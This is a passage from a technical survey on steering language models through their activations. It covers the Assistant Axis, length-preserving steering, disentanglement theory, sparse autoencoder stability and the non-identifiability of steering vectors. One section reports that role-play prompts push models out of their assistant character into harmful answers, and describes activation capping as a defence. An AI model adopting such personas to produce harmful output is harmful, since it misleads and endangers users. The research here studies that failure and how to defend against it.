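Steering was especially poor at giving the model a specific identity. For public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored 51.4 for how well the answer showed the behaviour, while prompting the same model scored 89.1. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 and prompting 87.9. Bas and Novak conclude that a steering vector can change a model's manner but cannot supply the facts needed for an impersonation. Face editing has a similar limit, since an age direction makes a face older but does not turn it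 into a particular person. The ranking of the categories is less certain, because personality traits peaked lower than stock characters such as pirates when Bas and Novak varied the steering strength.

### The assistant's character

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that represents a chat model's usual character. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer 240 questions while playing 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They averaged each model's activations for each role and for answers in its normal character. The axis is the normal-character average minus the mean of the role averages.

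To test it, they told the models to act as someone such as a lawyer or a debugger, then asked questions such as "Who are you?" Without steering, the models usually took on the job but still described themselves as AI systems. Steering them away from the assistant made them more likely to adopt a new identity. When told to be a debugger, Qwen gave its name as Qwen before steering, but afterward introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years of experience.

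Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma speak in a mystical, theatrical style, even though they had started in ordinary professional roles. This resembles the distance effect in face editing, where edits that start from different faces end at similar extremes. But the cause may differ, because later layers of a language model can respond to the steered activation in complicated ways.

This experiment changed the model's identity on purpose, so it doesn't show how often a vector for humour or brevity changes identity as a side effect. Lu and colleagues compared the axis with 240 trait vectors. Traits such as "transparent" and "grounded" point towards the assistant, while "dramatic" and "subversive" point away from it. Steering towards "dramatic" should therefore move the activation away from the assistant, although cosines have poorly predicted how a model's answers change. A direct test would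 steer each trait and then ask the model who it is.

Models also leave their usual character when they are not steered. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, they stayed close to the assistant character when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it when users described emotional problems or discussed the nature of AI. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but hardly predicted the change since the previous answer. The position therefore seems to depend mostly on what the user has just written.

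The axis measures how far a model is from its usual character, but not which character has replaced it. "Angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the assistant, yet the demon role led to more harmful answers. Across roles, the correlation between position on the axis and harmful answers was moderate, with an absolute value of 0.39 to 0.52.

Lu and colleagues also used the axis to keep models in character:

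h' = h − a · min(h · a − τ, 0)

Here a is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is a minimum value for h · a. The method raises h · a to τ if it is below τ, and otherwise leaves the activation unchanged. With the best settings found for Qwen and Llama, harmful answers to prompts that exploit role-play fell by nearly 60%, without lowering overall performance on four tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Correcting only unusual activations can therefore protect the assistant's character with little loss of ability.

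### Keeping an activation's length

Steering a language model often takes a much larger step than editing a face. A 5-unit face edit is 22% of the length of a 512-dimensional code and already produces values that almost never occur. Luo and colleagues found that a steering vector often has to be at least as long as the activation. Adding a vector of equal length at right angles turns the activation by 45 degrees and makes it 41% longer. These percentages are not directly comparable, because activations vary more in some directions than in others. Still, such large steps help explain why steering damages text.

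Several methods change the activation's direction but keep its length. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates it within a two-dimensional plane, and *Selective Steering* (2026) proves that its rotation preserves length. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) treats activations as points on a sphere and restores the original length after steering. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) uses spherical paths like White's and rotates activations less when they have little to do with the target.

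Rotating an activation preserves its length but does not remove entanglement. The rotation leaves all directions perpendicular to its plane unchanged, but the plane may overlap with directions that represent other behaviours. *Angular Steering* acknowledges that the plane should ideally be perpendicular to unrelated features, so the method faces the same difficulty as projection.

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested whether keeping the length constant protects the text. They split each activation into a part along the steering direction and a remainder, then set the new angle and the new length separately:

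h' = βr(γs + √(1 − γ²) q)

Here r is the activation's original length, and the unit vectors s and q are the steering direction and the direction of the remainder. The number γ is the cosine between the new activation and s, and β multiplies the length, so β = 1 leaves it unchanged.

The experiments steered truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Linear probes detected these concepts about equally well after all activations were scaled to the same length, while probes that received only the length did little better than chance. The concepts are therefore encoded mainly in the activation's direction. Length still affected the quality of the text. At γ = 0.7, making the activation 20% longer reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed the scores for the target behaviour by no more than about 2.5 percentage points.

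In the experiments, ordinary addition did less damage at high strengths than rotation to the same angle, as measured by perplexity and MMLU accuracy. The formula suggests a reason. If the activation starts at right angles to s, the remainder has the full length r. Rotating to γ = 0.7 keeps the total length fixed, which shrinks the remainder to 0.71r. Addition can reach the same angle without shrinking the remainder, by letting the total length grow to 1.4r. The remainder carries information about the topic and context, so preserving it may matter more than preserving the total length. Aparin and Gaintseva similarly suggest that a fixed length leaves less room for other information.

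Restoring the original length after adding the same vector at every token made little difference, which does not fit this explanation well. The size of the turn at each token also matters, and methods with the same average turn can distribute it differently across tokens.

### Returning activations to their usual range

Luo and colleagues tried to correct steered activations with a diffusion model trained on one billion normal activations from ordinary web text. Their method comes from image editing, where adding noise to an unrealistic picture and then removing it can produce a realistic one with similar content. They add the steering vector, mix the result with an equal share of random noise, and let the diffusion model remove the noise in 20 steps. More noise allows larger corrections but destroys more of the original information.

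The correction made text more fluent at the same strength of the target behaviour. It worked with 500 features from a sparse autoencoder, with vectors for positive sentiment, and with persona vectors, a method for steering character traits that Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025. For the "evil" trait in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, fluency was 34 out of 100 at strength 2 without the correction and at strength 3 with it. The correction thus allowed stronger steering at the same fluency, but 34 is still poor. In tests on sentiment, diffusion models trained with more computing power gave better results.

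An activation can be normal and still be wrong for the conversation. The diffusion model corrects each token separately and does not receive the unsteered activation, so it cannot directly check whether the topic or the speaker's character has been preserved. Luo and colleagues suggest giving it the unsteered activation to reduce the loss of information. Their ratings covered the target behaviour and fluency, so it is unclear whether the correction reduces identity drift or only makes the drifting text more fluent.

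### Why there is no agreed measure

Face recognition has a clear standard, which is whether two photographs show the same person. Researchers can collect many pairs of photographs and train a network to ignore differences in lighting, pose and expression. There is no similar standard for which properties of a language model must stay the same under steering.

Which properties a steering vector should preserve depends on its purpose. A vector for humour should leave the model's knowledge and character unchanged, but a vector for impersonating a historical figure should change the character and keep the knowledge. A vector that makes a model refuse dangerous requests is supposed to make its answers to those requests less helpful. As with gender in faces, the measured drift can include the intended change.

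The existing measures can also give conflicting results for the same answer. When Qwen introduced itself as Alex Carter, its answer was coherent and addressed the question, so it would score well on fluency and relevance, but it had lost the assistant's identity. Adding the measures together would hide this failure, and any weighting would depend on what the user cares about.

A threshold for drift would also have to allow for normal variation. An unsteered model's position on the Assistant Axis differs between a request for code and a discussion of its own nature. Researchers would therefore need to compare several steered and unsteered answers to each prompt, to separate the vector's effect from changes caused by the conversation or chance.

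## What does the impossibility theorem on disentanglement rule out?

Side effects would be easy to avoid if models learned disentangled representations, internal codes in which each coordinate controls only one underlying factor. In the late 2010s, many researchers hoped to get such codes by training on unlabelled images. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) proved that unlabelled images alone are not enough. For every generator with a disentangled code, there is another with an entangled code that produces the same images with the same frequencies, so no number of images can show which of the two is right.

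### Two codes for the same images

Suppose that a generator's code has two coordinates, z₁ for age and z₂ for smiling, and that they are independent draws from a standard bell curve. Now define a second code:

w₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

w₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

Both new coordinates have mean 0 and variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. For variables that jointly follow a bell curve, zero covariance implies independence, so w₁ and w₂ are also independent draws from a standard bell curve. The change of coordinates turns the axes by 45 degrees and flips one, but the cloud of codes looks the same because it is round.

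The change is reversible, since z₁ = (w₁ + w₂)/√2 and z₂ = (w₁ − w₂)/√2. A second generator could therefore take w, calculate z and draw the same face as the original. Given random codes, the two generators produce the same distribution of faces. But raising w₁ by 1 raises both age and smiling by 0.71.

The entangled code in this example still has a latent direction that changes only age. Adding 0.71 to both w₁ and w₂ raises z₁ by 1 and leaves z₂ unchanged. But the images alone aren't enough to identify that direction. If the second code is a curved function of the first, there may be no straight direction that changes only age.

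### The theorem and its proof

The theorem covers any code z with at least two coordinates that are independent and have a probability density. For any such code, there are infinitely many invertible functions f, from the range of z to itself, with these two properties:

P(f(z) ≤ u) = P(z ≤ u) for every u

∂f_i(u)/∂u_j ≠ 0 for every i and j, almost everywhere

The code f(z) has the same distribution as z (top line). Changing any coordinate of z changes every coordinate of f(z) (bottom line), so the two codes are completely entangled.

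Turning the axes works for a bell curve because the cloud is round. Locatello and colleagues extend this to other distributions by converting them to a bell curve and back:

1. Replace each coordinate with its percentile, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each percentile with the value at that percentile of a standard bell curve.
3. Multiply by an orthogonal matrix without zeros, which turns or reflects the round cloud and mixes all the coordinates.
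4. Reverse step 2 and then step 1.

For example, take two coordinates that are uniform between 0 and 1, and use the 45-degree mixture. The code (0.50, 0.84) becomes (0, 1) on the bell-curve scale, then (0.71, −0.71) after mixing, and finally (0.76, 0.24). Raising only the first coordinate, from 0.50 to 0.84, changes both output coordinates, giving (0.92, 0.50). Infinitely many matrices are suitable, and each gives a different f.

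Earlier versions of this result come from independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to recover independent sources from mixtures of them, such as separate voices from recordings of a crowded room. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing function can be anything. They published the full version in 1999. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) traces the construction to Georges Darmois in 1952. For any two variables, it defines

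g(x₁, x₂) = P(X₂ < x₂ | X₁ = x₁)

If x₁ is a child's age and x₂ is the child's height, g is the child's height percentile among children of the same age. This percentile is independent of age, so age and the percentile could be the two "independent components". But height and the child's age percentile among children of that height are also independent, so independence can't identify the true sources. Locatello and colleagues also showed how to construct codes that are completely entangled with each other.

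The problem is solvable if the mixture is linear and at most one source follows a bell curve. A sum of independent variables is usually closer to a bell curve than the variables themselves, so ICA can recover the sources, up to order, sign and scale, by finding the combinations least like a bell curve. VAEs and GANs usually draw their codes from a bell curve, which rules out this solution too.

### How much the random seed mattered

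Locatello and colleagues also ran experiments, training more than 12,000 models. They compared six methods on seven sets of simple images, such as shapes, cars and toys, for which they knew the true factors. All six methods are VAEs with an extra or stronger penalty that pushes the coordinates of the code towards independence. The researchers ran each method at six penalty strengths, with 50 random seeds per strength, and scored the results on six measures of disentanglement.

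The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed. Because of the seed, runs with a poor setting often scored higher than runs with a good one.

The researchers couldn't pick out the good runs without labels either, because reconstruction error and other label-free scores were poor guides to disentanglement. They also took the setting that had scored best in one run and compared it with a randomly chosen model. With a new seed but the same images and measure, the chosen setting did at least as well as the random model 81% of the time. On different images, this fell to 59%, not much better than chance.

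The penalties made the sampled coordinates uncorrelated but, as the theorem suggests, didn't reliably disentangle them. The theorem may not explain all the variation between seeds, because training can also get stuck at different imperfect solutions.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies when the learner has only unlabelled examples and any generator is equally plausible, so it doesn't imply that disentangled codes are impossible or that training never finds them. In *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), Locatello and colleagues point out that even infinite data would not help under those conditions, but that real data and networks have structure that may favour one code over another. Karras and colleagues assume such structure when they argue that StyleGAN's training favours a less entangled W.

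A few labels can also be enough to train and select disentangled models. *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (Locatello, 2021) reports that imprecise labels for 0.01% to 0.5% of the images were sufficient on seven data sets. In a collection of 100,000 images, that is 10 to 500 labeled images.

*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) assumes that each example comes with an extra observed variable u, such as a class label or the time of recording, and that the factors are independent once u is known. To see why this helps, suppose that z₁ and z₂ both have variance 1 in one group of images, but z₁ has variance 4 in another. In the second group, the covariance of w₁ and w₂ is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so they are no longer independent and the data rule out the entangled code.

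Khemakhem and colleagues prove that under certain conditions, the true factors can be recovered except for their order and a separate, possibly nonlinear rescaling of each. The generator must give different outputs for different codes, and u must take enough values that affect the factors in different ways. For n factors whose means and variances both change, the theorem requires 2n + 1 values. In a test on artificial data with five factors and 40 groups, the recovered factors had an average correlation of over 0.95 with the true ones. An ordinary VAE and two of the penalised methods failed.

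However, the ambiguity remains if the factors follow bell curves and only their means differ between groups, because w₁ and w₂ then stay independent in every group. Steering with a difference of means uses this kind of shift, so it isolates a factor only if the examples are balanced, as in White's repair.

*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) uses pairs of images that share some factors, such as two nearby frames of a video. If two faces differ only in age, their z codes differ in one coordinate, but their w codes differ in both coordinates. So if we know that exactly one factor changed, we can reject w, even if we don't know which factor it was.

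Their theorem requires a smooth, invertible generator and a known, fixed number of changed factors. Different pairs must also share different factors, with enough variety to isolate each one. In practice, their method estimates which factors changed by encoding both images and finding the coordinates that differ least. It then replaces each of these with its average across the two images, so the two codes share them.

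The researchers trained 6,000 models on pairs of images and compared them with 9,000 trained without supervision, on five data sets, including real images of a robot arm. Training on pairs gave clearly better disentanglement, especially when few factors changed between the two images. The training loss also helped identify good models without labels. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) had already established when pairs and partial labels guarantee disentanglement, but its guarantees for pairs required knowing which factors the images shared.

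**Sparsity.** Suppose z₁ and z₂ are usually zero and almost never both non-zero. When plotted, the codes then form a cross along the two axes. Every point on the cross except its centre has one non-zero coordinate in z but two in w, so choosing the code with fewer non-zero coordinates selects z.

The same idea works when there are more features than dimensions. Let an activation be x = Dy, where the columns of D are the feature directions and y has at most m non-zero entries. The spark of D is the smallest number of columns that are linearly dependent. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) explains that y is unique if the spark is greater than 2m. If two different values of y gave the same x, their difference would have at most 2m non-zero entries and D would map it to zero. Then 2m or fewer columns of D would be linearly dependent, so the spark would be at most 2m.

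This result assumes that D is known, but a sparse autoencoder has to learn it. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that the features themselves are identifiable under further conditions, including a limit on how many occur in each example. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds that sparse autoencoders can fully recover features that are extremely sparse and don't overlap, but that less sparse features can shrink or vanish.

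### How GANSpace found directions without labels

Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, found many usable latent directions without labelled images by combining statistics with human judgement. For StyleGAN, they converted many random codes from Z to W and calculated the principal components of the W codes. These are perpendicular axes ordered by how much the codes vary along them. People then moved along each axis with a slider, named the change they saw, and chose the layers in which to apply it.

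The method would not work directly in Z, where the points vary equally in every direction, so no axis stands out. In W, the points vary more in some directions than in others, and this determines the axes. BigGAN has no W, so Härkönen and colleagues calculated the components at its first linear layer and used regression to find the matching directions in Z.

The axes turned out to be meaningful. When the researchers fixed the first eight coordinates of StyleGAN2's faces and randomised the other 504, the pose stayed the same while the person's appearance changed. Fixing eight random directions instead preserved almost nothing.

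But several of the largest components mixed attributes. The second combined head rotation with gender, and the third combined rotation, age, gender and background. Applying the second component to only the first three layers changed mostly rotation. The coordinates along these components were nearly independent of each other, so near-independence did not prevent entanglement in practice.

Choosing which layers to edit didn't remove every side effect. Making a car sportier also put it on an open road, and turning a dog's head often opened its mouth. Some edits had little or no effect on certain faces. For example, the wrinkle direction aged adults but hardly changed children. Härkönen and colleagues attribute such patterns to the training photographs.

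GANSpace is compatible with the theorem because it relies on the structure of W and on people's judgement. Its statistics narrow a large space to a short list of candidate directions, and people supply the supervision by naming these directions and deciding where to apply them.

### Do sparse autoencoders find the same features twice?

In a language model, the activations take the place of the images, and the unknown factors are whatever concepts the model represents. The theorem is relevant to any method that looks for those factors in activations alone. Principal components of activations have the same limitation as in GANSpace. The data determine the axes if the variances differ, but an axis along which the activations vary widely can combine several behaviours.

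Sparse autoencoders also learn from unlabelled activations, but they assume sparsity, so the theorem doesn't rule out their success. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that it is poorly understood whether they meet the conditions for a unique answer, and that their simple encoders may be unable to find the best sparse codes. One practical check is to train the same autoencoder from different random starting weights and see whether it learns the same features each time.

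Sparse autoencoders often learn different features in separate training runs, even on the same data. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of features were shared between runs of an autoencoder with 131,000 features, trained on part of Llama 3 8B. They concluded that such features are a useful way to break up activations, not a definitive list of what the model uses.

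*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) measured how often individual features reappear across training runs. The study trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on the same GPT-2 activations in the same order. A feature counted as reappearing in another run if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of any feature in that run. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. The models and dictionary sizes differ too much for a direct comparison with Paulo and Belrose's 30%.

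The results depended on how the autoencoder keeps most features at zero. TopK keeps only the largest k values, and the hierarchical version trains for several values of k at once. An L1 penalty discourages large totals, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature. Here "stable" features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and "unstable" ones in at most 5%:

| Type | Active features per token | Variance reconstructed | Stable | Unstable |
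|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

In this comparison, the types that reconstructed activations more accurately had fewer stable features. The trade-off is not strict, since JumpReLU with 93 active features matched the 90.2% accuracy of TopK with 80, yet 60% of its features were stable, against 50% for TopK. More training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of TopK features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

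Unstable features have less effect on the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to compensate for unstable features being active less often, and this still degraded the reconstructions and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing the stable ones did. Unstable features also responded more often to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

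Although the individual features changed between runs, together they spanned much the same part of the activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data in 32 dimensions, using 80 features that pointed in general directions and 20 that lay in one plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but each feature learned for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. One reason is that any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most 3, and the spark condition no longer guarantees uniqueness once two features can be active together. The autoencoder can then describe the plane with different sets of directions, much as z and w describe the same faces. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that this may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

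A feature can have a convincing label without being reproducible. In autoencoders trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, but automatically written descriptions of them could score well. Anyone planning to steer with a feature should therefore check that it recurs across several training runs. Pooling the features that recur most often can produce a more stable autoencoder, and in GPT-2 there was no apparent loss of accuracy after brief retraining.

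Even a stable feature may have side effects when used for steering. Two features that "match" at a cosine of 0.7 can point about 45 degrees apart, so they could affect other behaviours quite differently. A feature can also recur exactly and still be entangled, just as repeating GANSpace's analysis on the same generator would again give a component that mixes rotation with gender. Gerasimov and colleagues did not steer with their features, so it remains untested whether the stable ones have fewer side effects.

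### Why contrast pairs are different

The theorem does not directly apply to steering vectors from contrast pairs, because the person who writes the pairs supplies labels. Locatello and colleagues' positive result for pairs does not show that such vectors are free of side effects, because it requires each pair to match on every factor that isn't meant to change, and every factor to vary across the collection. A typical set of contrast pairs varies one behaviour, and often changes length or tone along with it.

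Locatello and colleagues gave some methods the identity of just one factor that had changed within a pair, and these methods treated all the others as shared. This usually helped when that factor was the only change, but disentanglement got significantly worse when other factors had changed too. Someone who builds an honesty vector from pairs that also differ in length makes the same mistake, because they treat length as shared when it isn't. The resulting side effects come from inaccurate supervision, and better pairs can reduce them. The theorem concerns a different problem, an ambiguity that remains however much unlabelled data there is.

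## Does a model's behaviour determine its steering vector?

Contrast pairs avoid the impossibility theorem because they are labelled, but they leave another ambiguity. If one vector makes a model's answers more formal, vectors pointing in other directions may have the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that infinitely many such vectors always exist, so behaviour can't show which direction represents formality. Their argument holds approximately in real models, although their experiments add little support. For side effects, it matters more whether these vectors also change other behaviours in the same way.

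### The null-space argument

The score that a language model gives each possible next token is called a logit. For a small edit on one prompt,

change in logits ≈ αJv

Here J is the Jacobian, a matrix with one row for each token and one column for each coordinate of the activation. Each row is the readout direction of one token's logit. If J turns some vector v₀ into zero, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so adding v₀ to the steering vector v doesn't change the output. The set of all such vectors is the null space of J. It also contains every multiple of v₀, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect as v.

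Suppose a model has three coordinates and two outputs, a formality score and a warmth score, with readout directions (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The vector v = (1, 0, 0) raises formality by 1 and leaves warmth unchanged. The vector (1, 1, −1) is at right angles to both readouts, so it changes neither score. Subtracting it from v gives (0, −1, 1), which has the same effect as v but is at right angles to it. Subtracting it twice gives (−1, −2, 2), which also has the same effect but points more than 90 degrees away from v. A zero or negative cosine therefore doesn't prove that two vectors have different effects.

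### Nearly null directions

The argument holds only if J has a null space. J's shape doesn't guarantee one, because a language model has far more tokens in its vocabulary than coordinates in its activations. Venkatesh and Kurapath instead rely on evidence that the output is sensitive to only a few directions.

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, calculated exact Jacobians for each layer of Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 text samples. The most amplified direction in a layer typically grew 100 to 1,000,000 times as much as the least amplified one. This ratio would be infinite if the layer erased any direction completely. But when they multiplied the Jacobians of all 32 layers, nearly all the sensitivity lay in about seven of the 4,096 directions, compared with 436 for the last layer alone. These figures are approximate for ordinary prompts, since they ran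 each layer on a single token without its context.

The model therefore has many nearly null directions, but perhaps no exactly null ones. A small addition along a nearly null direction would not noticeably change the output, but a large enough one would. In the proof, by contrast, the addition can be any size.

The Jacobian also changes with the prompt. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied four models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. For each model, they calculated 768 Jacobians from the middle layer to the last, using 96 texts that included computer code, poems, recipes and encyclopaedia articles in six languages. The Jacobians differed from one another, and their average was unlike the individual ones.

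In the invented model, suppose another prompt changes the readout direction for formality to (1, 0, 0). The vector v still raises formality by 1, but (0, −1, 1) now has no effect. Two vectors are interchangeable in general only if their difference is null on every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath's definition requires this, but their proof assumes that all prompts share a null space.

### Testing random additions

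Venkatesh and Kurapath tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They built each steering vector from 50 contrast pairs and added it at the middle layer. They then added a random direction perpendicular to the vector and compared the results on 100 new prompts, scoring the trait with existing classifiers.

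They measured the difference with Cohen's d, which is calculated like Braun's d′, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible. Over ten random directions per trait, it averaged 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. With 100 prompts in each set, chance alone would give about 0.11 if the two sets of scores varied independently. The additions therefore had no clear effect in this test.

However, the additions may have been too small. Each had a length of 1, and the paper doesn't give the length of v. If v had a length of 10, the addition would turn it by less than 6 degrees. A direction at right angles to v also isn't necessarily null, because a null direction must be at right angles to every row of J. In the invented model, (0, 0, 1) is at right angles to v but raises both scores by 1.

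Some effects were larger. With 50 random directions per trait, the average effect was between 0.24 and 0.29 for sentiment in both models and politeness in Llama. In a test across different kinds of prompt, it reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on prompts like those used to build the vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to the classifiers' scores varying more for these traits. This explanation is unconvincing, because more variance would make Cohen's d smaller for the same gap between averages.

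In another test, Venkatesh and Kurapath used additions as long as v and measured how far the next-token logits moved. The additions moved the logits 54% to 105% as far as v had, whereas null additions would not have moved them at all. Some of this movement may be harmless, because raising every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise a different comparison. Adding to v an orthogonal vector of the same length changed the logits only 47% to 73% as much as replacing v with a random vector of that length. Geometry alone would produce a difference, because the addition moves the activation by the length of v, while the replacement removes v and adds a vector typically at right angles to it, which is a move √2 times as long. If the model were equally sensitive in all directions, the ratio would be 1/√2, or 71%. Qwen's ratios were 67% to 73%.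 Llama's were lower, as we would expect if v affects the logits more than a random vector does, because replacing v also removes its larger effect.

They also estimated the size of the null space from activations on 200 prompts. The activations varied substantially in about 60 directions in Llama and 116 to 139 in Qwen, and they treated the rest as having no effect on the output. But 200 activations can vary in at most 199 directions in any model. In addition, Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction with a strong, consistent effect on the output can account for an arbitrarily small share of the variation in activations. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check whether the directions with little variation are the same as those with no effect on the output.

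### Two nearly opposite vectors

The paper compares two ways of finding a vector, the difference of means and the first principal component of the activations. Across five traits and two models, the cosine between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, but the difference in trait scores was never more than about 0.25 in Cohen's d. For sentiment in Llama, the cosine was −0.54 and the difference in scores was only 0.19.

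Two vectors would also score alike if neither changed the trait. Venkatesh and Kurapath write that their vectors reliably changed behaviour and plot trait scores at strengths from 0 to 3, but they give no numbers for how much either vector changed a trait compared with the unsteered model. The logit test shows that the difference-of-means vectors changed the output, but not that they changed the trait.

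The vectors' signs are another reason for doubt. A principal component has no natural sign, so the method could equally well return the opposite vector. The three negative cosines suggest that nobody chose the signs to match the trait. If these vectors had strong effects that reversed with their sign, about half of them should have pushed the trait the wrong way. The chance of getting all ten signs right would be 1 in 1,024. The scores more likely match because the vectors have weak effects on the traits.

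Other experiments give mixed results. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how each prompt's activation changed when they added an instruction to express a concept. They split the steering vector into a part along this change and a part orthogonal to it, then shrank the orthogonal part. Gemma-2B then expressed the concept, and produced invalid output, only at higher steering strengths, so the orthogonal part did affect the output. It may have mattered because, unlike a random addition, it came from the concept's own examples.

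*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports training three mutually orthogonal vectors to improve reasoning. Accuracy fell with each additional vector, whereas earlier work had found that orthogonal vectors can perform about equally well. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), a vector built from one set of questions also worked on another set, despite having low cosine similarity with vectors built from other data. But that vector acted at a much earlier layer than the others, so the low similarity is weak evidence that one layer contains several equivalent directions.

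### Harmless and harmful duplicates

If two vectors have the same effect on every output for every prompt, the choice between them matters only to someone who wants to know how the model represents the behaviour. Vectors that have the same effect on the target behaviour but different effects elsewhere are a practical problem, because some have side effects that others don't.

In the invented model, the vectors that match v on both scores form a line. If only formality has to match, they fill a plane, which includes (1, 1, 0). That vector raises both formality and warmth by 1, but a test of formality alone cannot distinguish it from v.

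A real model leaves much more room for such differences. If a vector has 4,096 coordinates and the target score is linear, the vector can vary in 4,095 independent ways without changing its effect on the target. Each further behaviour that researchers measure removes at most one of these ways. Two vectors matched on all 67 behaviours that Ong and colleagues study could still differ in at least 4,029 independent ways, some of which could affect behaviours that nobody had measured.

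The same freedom lets us avoid side effects. If we know the readout direction for warmth, we can replace (1, 1, 0) with (1, 0, 0) and keep the full effect on formality without changing warmth. With linear scores, this works whenever the target's readout direction is not a linear combination of the readout directions for the attributes we want to leave unchanged.

Image editing has the same problem. For example, InterFaceGAN's grey-hair edit also added wrinkles. For language models, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compares steering methods on the target behaviour and on eleven measures of side effects. The ranking of the methods changes from measure to measure, so success on the target behaviour isn't enough to determine which vector is best.

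Venkatesh and Kurapath's trait scores cannot distinguish the two kinds of duplicate, because the classifiers rated only the trait being steered. Their logit test covers every possible next token, so it can detect other changes, and they found large ones. But they scored traits only for additions of length 1, so we don't know whether the longer additions also preserved the target trait.

### Recovering concepts from varied data

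More varied data can rule out some competing directions. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) defines the value of a concept as a · z, where z is the internal code of a text or image and a is a fixed vector. For example, a · z might measure how red an object is. The paper assumes one general dataset and several filtered ones, such as only dark red objects or only small objects.

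They prove that n + 2 collections are typically enough to recover the values of n concepts, up to their order, scale and starting point. For five concepts, that is seven collections, even if the code has 1,000 coordinates. The theorem requires a smooth, invertible generator, linearly independent concept vectors, and filters whose errors follow a bell curve. The collections must also vary enough. For every two concepts, at least one collection must be filtered by the first but not the second. The theorem doesn't require knowing which filters produced which collection.

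In tests on artificial data with two to four concepts, the recovered values had average correlations of 0.86 to 0.98 with the true ones.

The theorem determines how to read a concept, but not a unique vector for changing it. Many vectors can raise one recovered value and leave the other n − 1 unchanged, and these vectors may affect concepts outside the set differently. Rajendran and colleagues therefore steer with the average difference between true and false answers. This average isolates truth only if the pairs are balanced in everything else, as they are in White's repair.

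They tested a variation on this average in a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters. Their method gives more weight to example pairs that resemble the current prompt, so the steering vector changes with the input. KL divergence measures how much the model's predictions changed overall:

| Method | Accuracy on TruthfulQA | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.7% | 0 |
| Linear probe's direction | 27.0% | 0.06 |
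| Difference of means | 28.8% | 0.27 |
| Weighted by similarity to the prompt | 29.5% | 0.41 |

The new method was 0.7 percentage points more accurate than the difference of means, but it changed the model's predictions about 50% more, as measured by KL divergence. That measure includes the intended change, so the table doesn't show how much of the increase was a side effect. The experiment steered only one concept and assumed that the model already represented truth linearly, so it did not test the recovery theorem.

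### Learning from several shifts at once

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, prove a result about steering vectors themselves. They use pairs of texts that differ in several unknown concepts. One description of a pair of glasses might differ from another in colour, texture and attractiveness, but not in shape. If the model represents concepts linearly, the difference between the two activations is

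δ = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + ... + s_k a_k

Each a is the direction of one concept, and each s is the size of its shift, which is zero if the concept did not change. A sparse shift autoencoder learns to rebuild this difference, instead of the activation itself, from as few shifts as possible.

The preference for few shifts rules out mixed directions such as a₁ + a₂ and a₁ − a₂, just as sparsity ruled out the entangled code in the previous section. Steering with either mixed direction would change both concepts.

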